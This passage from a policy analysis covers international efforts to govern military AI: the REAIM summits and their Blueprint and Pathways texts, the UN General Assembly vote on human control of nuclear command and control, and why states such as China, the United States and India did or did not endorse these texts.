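These statements are easy to find and compare, but they reveal little about the systems themselves. States keep nuclear command and control isolated and secret, so a foreign government has no realistic prospect of examining the software. It could still ask for several things that a nuclear-armed state might publish without exposing a weakness:

- a list of the actions that the state treats as critical, including whether it counts the filtering of warning data
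- a rule that officers must confirm an alarm with a second, independent kind of sensor before they report an attack
- the name of the office that can suspend an AI system, and whether it has ever done so
- the share of planted false alarms that officers caught in exercises

The last item would be the most informative, but governments are least likely to release it because an adversary could learn from a poor result. Even a complete set of answers would be reliable only if the state was honest, but it would give other governments something more specific to question than a general promise to keep humans in the loop.

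### The vote on resolution 80/23

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, in which it asked nuclear-armed states for part of this information. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the resolution as the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they include AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell relevant forums how they put this into practice. The preamble quotes both the Biden-Xi formula and the Franco-British version of the wording in the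 Blueprint.

On its face, the resolution covers more than paragraph 5. It applies to whole systems, so a state could not exclude an AI filter by calling its work routine. States could still dispute whether early-warning sensors belong to command, control and communications. RSIS includes situational awareness systems in its definition, which would cover the sensors.

Mexico, which introduced the draft, stressed that it created no new mechanism or process and had no budgetary implications, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt voted in favour but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported the text (United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)).

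The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Three endorsers of the Blueprint opposed a demand for human control, and a fourth, Pakistan, abstained.

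Their explanations concern the resolution's content and balance more than the principle:

- The United States, the United Kingdom and France said they could not support a text that did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command and control, according to RSIS.
- Russia considered it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves.
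- Pakistan argued that the resolution overlooked AI risks outside command and control, as well as differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose.

The three Western governments' criticism has some basis in the text, since the preamble mentions opportunities for AI in verifying disarmament but none in command and control. Some states without nuclear weapons had similar concerns. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but said that the text could have paid more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that it did not address the specific features of human control over nuclear weapons.

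Yet a demand for human control does not prevent a state from using AI where it helps. The request for published doctrines and the prospect of further debate may have been harder to accept. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The paragraph votes offer some support for this view. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records eight votes against and 44 abstentions on the paragraph that only put the subject on the following year's agenda.

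The vote shows that the three Western endorsers' support for paragraph 5 does not extend to a UN text asking them to publish how they apply it. The United States and France repeated the principle in their reports to the 2026 NPT conference, so the vote is not evidence that the three have abandoned it.

Efforts to go further have made little progress. The Pathways to Action has no nuclear clause, despite the Global Commission's call for a binding agreement. A state that endorsed only the Pathways has therefore taken no position on nuclear weapons through REAIM. Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for the session that opened in September 2026, but it is unclear whether members have voted on a successor text.

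At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. Their declaration explicitly mentions AI in early-warning systems, while it is debatable whether the Blueprint covers that use. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

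## Who endorsed the Blueprint, who did not, and how support has changed

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the official count of 61 supporting states two days after the summit. Most news stories use "about 60", the rounded figure in Lee's Reuters report from the closing day. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) rounded both support and attendance, giving 60 of 100 countries.

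The number of states that declined is less certain because there are two attendance figures. Participants came from 96 countries, and subtracting the 61 endorsers leaves 35. But participants included academics and company staff, and a country represented only by them did not really decline. The ministry counted "over 90" states with government representatives at the ministerial roundtable, which leaves about 30. Lee's "roughly 30" refers to these states, which sent a government representative but did not support the text. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives figures that do not add up (96 countries present, 61 signing and 30 declining) because it combines the two counts.

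The total may also have grown since, as the Blueprint ends by inviting more states to join.

### What is known about the 61

The ministry's announcement does not name the 61 states, and no official list appears to be public. To find out whether a particular state endorsed the Blueprint, a reader has to look for a government statement or a reliable report. The table shows 15 states, about a quarter of the total. It includes the Netherlands, South Korea and Kenya on the assumption that the summit's hosts supported their own text.

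| Region | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States |
| Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Brunei, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Africa | Kenya |

Several of the European names come from DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024), and Australia and Japan come from *International Guidelines for Military AI*. Journalists mostly named prominent countries, which is probably the main reason the list has only one African state and no Latin American ones.

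According to a complete count for Southeast Asia by RSIS, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint by January 2025. Indonesia, Vietnam and Thailand, which have some of the region's largest armed forces, had not.

Supporters of the Blueprint included the United States, its main allies and Ukraine, which was already using AI-enabled drones in combat. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed it, while China, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea did not.

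### Russia, India and Israel

The hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, so its absence in 2024 was not a refusal. But Vestner and Cleobury report that at UN discussions in June 2026, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on others.

India and Israel attended the Seoul summit but chose not to sign the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. India's decision is hard to explain from the Blueprint's principles alone. At the same discussions in June 2026, India's ambassador said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reports. Paragraph 9(c) of the Blueprint contains almost the same words. India may have objected to another paragraph, or to making commitments outside the UN, but there is no firm evidence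 for either.

Israel's reluctance seems to extend beyond the Blueprint. In 2025 it voted against both General Assembly resolutions on military AI, including one that mainly arranged a meeting.

### Why China did not endorse

Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation in Seoul, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). Ma urged all countries, especially the major powers, to use military AI prudently, respect each other's security concerns and prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk assessment and staff training, which resemble measures in the Blueprint.

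The day after the summit, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about China's participation. Mao listed five principles that the delegation had presented: a prudent and responsible attitude, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), does not mention the Blueprint or explain why China withheld support. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping China's decision but did not explain it either.

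Outside observers have offered three explanations for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint. Just Security calls the nuclear clause the main reason. The timing fits, since the clause was new in 2024 and China had accepted the Call to Action without it, but the Blueprint's references to weapons and international humanitarian law were also new. GZERO Media also linked the decision to the clause, noting that the White House had earlier said China refused to commit to keeping nuclear decisions with humans. That account comes from a rival government and concerns China's general position rather than the negotiations in Seoul.

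China accepted the narrower Biden-Xi statement two months later, so it probably did not object in Seoul to the basic principle of human control. It may have objected to the wider scope of the Blueprint's clause, or it may have preferred to exchange the same promise directly with the United States rather than accept it in a document that other states had drafted.

Some observers suspect that China wanted to avoid anything that might slow its military competition with the United States, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. This is the weakest of the three explanations, because the Blueprint does not limit any weapon and states that work on responsible AI should not hamper research. The United States also endorsed it despite being in the same competition.

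The third explanation is that China prefers to work through the UN. It launched its own Global Initiative for AI Governance in October 2023, eight months after supporting the Call to Action. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity. China has since voted for a UN resolution on military AI and supported a new UN process on the subject, but it did not endorse the Pathways to Action in February 2026.

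The last of these decisions is the best evidence that the nuclear clause cannot fully explain China's position, because the Pathways has no such clause. This evidence is not conclusive, because the Pathways is also more specific than the Blueprint about how armed forces should test and monitor AI, and China may have disliked that. The nuclear clause was probably an obstacle in 2024, but China's preference for the UN fits more of its conduct since then.

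### The fall in support at A Coruña

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its organisers had planned it for the second half of 2025, and RSIS believes the process lost some momentum because of the delay. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that only 35 of the 85 states that attended endorsed the Pathways to Action at first. RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February. By July, the official list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 states.

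| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (February 2023) | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint (September 2024) | 61 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (February 2026) | 35 at first, 45 by July | No | No |

The fairest comparison is between the early counts, 61 for the Blueprint and 35 for the Pathways. About two-thirds of the governments represented in Seoul supported the Blueprint, while about 40% of those in A Coruña supported the Pathways straight away. Ten states joined later, so some governments had needed more time and had not refused.

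Most of the remaining support comes from Europe. Of the 45 states on Spain's list, 31 are European, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia. Six are in Asia and the Pacific, four are in Africa (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal), three are in Latin America, and one is Canada.

Poland, Slovakia and the three Baltic states did not endorse the Pathways, although they belong to both the European Union and NATO. In all, 24 of NATO's 32 members endorsed the document. The nuclear-armed states that endorsed it were France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan.

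At least 16 of the 61 states that supported the Blueprint have not endorsed the Pathways. The number is higher if any of the 45 states that endorsed the Pathways had not supported the Blueprint. Most of the states that dropped out cannot be identified without a list of the Blueprint's supporters. Of the 15 states in the earlier table, only the United States and Brunei have not endorsed the Pathways.

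### The change in US policy

Under President Biden, the United States was active in the first two summits. It also led the Political Declaration, whose supporters held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. That process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security.

In January 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) released a new AI strategy. According to Just Security, it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and accepts "any lawful use" of AI. A military that followed the "any lawful use" standard would comply with the law, as the Blueprint calls for, but existing law does not clearly require everything else in paragraph 9, such as staff who can explain what the software produces.

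The new policy was already visible in US votes at the UN. In 2024 the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI. On 6 November 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against a similar text in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Klare reports that the US delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution mainly urged states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and arranged three days of talks, so the objection makes more sense as a warning about where such talks might lead than as a description of the text.

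The United States still sent a delegation to A Coruña, though a much smaller one than it sent to Seoul. Vestner and Cleobury note that the United States has not rejected REAIM in the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. None of its policy changes formally cancelled its endorsement of the Blueprint.

The US retreat probably affected other governments too. Horowitz and Kahn argue that states unsure of their relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. RSIS points to similar tensions, including European concern that the United States might annex Greenland. These accounts are plausible, but most US allies in NATO signed anyway, so pressure from Washington cannot have been decisive for them.

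### How the subject reached the UN General Assembly

After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. In 2024 the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 by a large majority, putting military AI on its agenda and asking the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and civil society. His report the following year recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on the subject.

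The second resolution, 80/58, mandated a meeting to discuss that report. The First Committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the UN. China voted in favour.

The meeting took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), they did not agree on any of these measures, and Russia firmly opposed binding ones. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026) describes general agreement that states should meet again, but no agreement on what should follow.

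Most states wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Russia said it could accept a dialogue if all decisions needed consensus and all the major powers took part, and it proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. Vestner and Cleobury say this proposal was perhaps mischievous, because US opposition to an agenda item on emerging technologies had already prevented the commission from meeting formally that year.

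On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution with 171 votes in favour, five more than the year before. Nguyen (2026) reports in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. The term is vaguer than "working group". The dialogue's value will depend on how often states meet and whether they can adopt recommendations.

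The committee had to decide three weeks before the review conference for the separate talks on autonomous weapons, so it did not know how those talks would proceed. Just Security had warned that if the talks did not receive a full mandate to negotiate, many states would want to pursue a treaty through the General Assembly and would then be unlikely to start another formal process on military AI in general. The conference did not grant a full mandate, so the two subjects may still compete for the Assembly's time.

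### Whether the UN track will replace the summits

In June 2026, Kenya announced that it would host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. RSIS had written in February that it was unclear whether there would be another. The Netherlands and South Korea support both the summits and the UN process, and RSIS regards the UN resolutions as a way to bring ideas from the summits to more states.

RSIS also calls it misleading to blame the UN track for the low number of endorsements in A Coruña, because the same two governments lead both processes. But other governments could still have decided that a summit text mattered less once they could discuss the subject at the UN, whatever the sponsors intended. China's conduct fits that explanation, though nobody has shown how many other states reasoned the same way.

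The UN's main advantage is its reach. In Seoul the Dutch defence minister said that "we will never have the whole world on board", but 171 of the UN's 193 members supported the 2026 resolution, compared with 61 endorsements for the Blueprint. However, a state that votes for further talks accepts very little compared with the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs of principles, so much of the UN's wider support may disappear once states start to negotiate what armed forces should do.

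The General Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a process based on consensus might attract the United States and Russia, since either could block a result it disliked. However, Russia opposes binding measures and the United States opposes UN governance of AI altogether, so a process that needed both to agree might produce a text weaker than the Blueprint.

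The REAIM summits bring together companies, researchers and military staff as well as diplomats. Horowitz and Kahn see them as a bridge between UN talks, which often focus on restrictions, and armed forces that want to learn how to use AI safely. They suggest REAIM could also take over some of the training and assistance once provided under the Political Declaration. Vestner and Cleobury think the Nairobi summit could help most by giving developing countries better access to the companies that build the technology.

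Even this advantage is shrinking. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June 2026, with funding from the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). In October it announced a forum on military AI for participants from every relevant sector, though its director was vague about what the forum would do. If the forum works, companies and officials will be able to meet there without a summit, and Russia will be able to attend.

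The two tracks currently complement each other, because the UN has wide participation but no detailed text, and REAIM has detailed texts but fewer supporters. Keeping both tracks will be hardest on small foreign ministries, which already struggle to staff the UN's many working groups. The summits would be easier to justify if they stopped issuing a new declaration each time and focused on practical help, as RSIS recommends. Governments could then negotiate general principles at the UN and use the Nairobi meeting to compare test methods, legal reviews and contracts.
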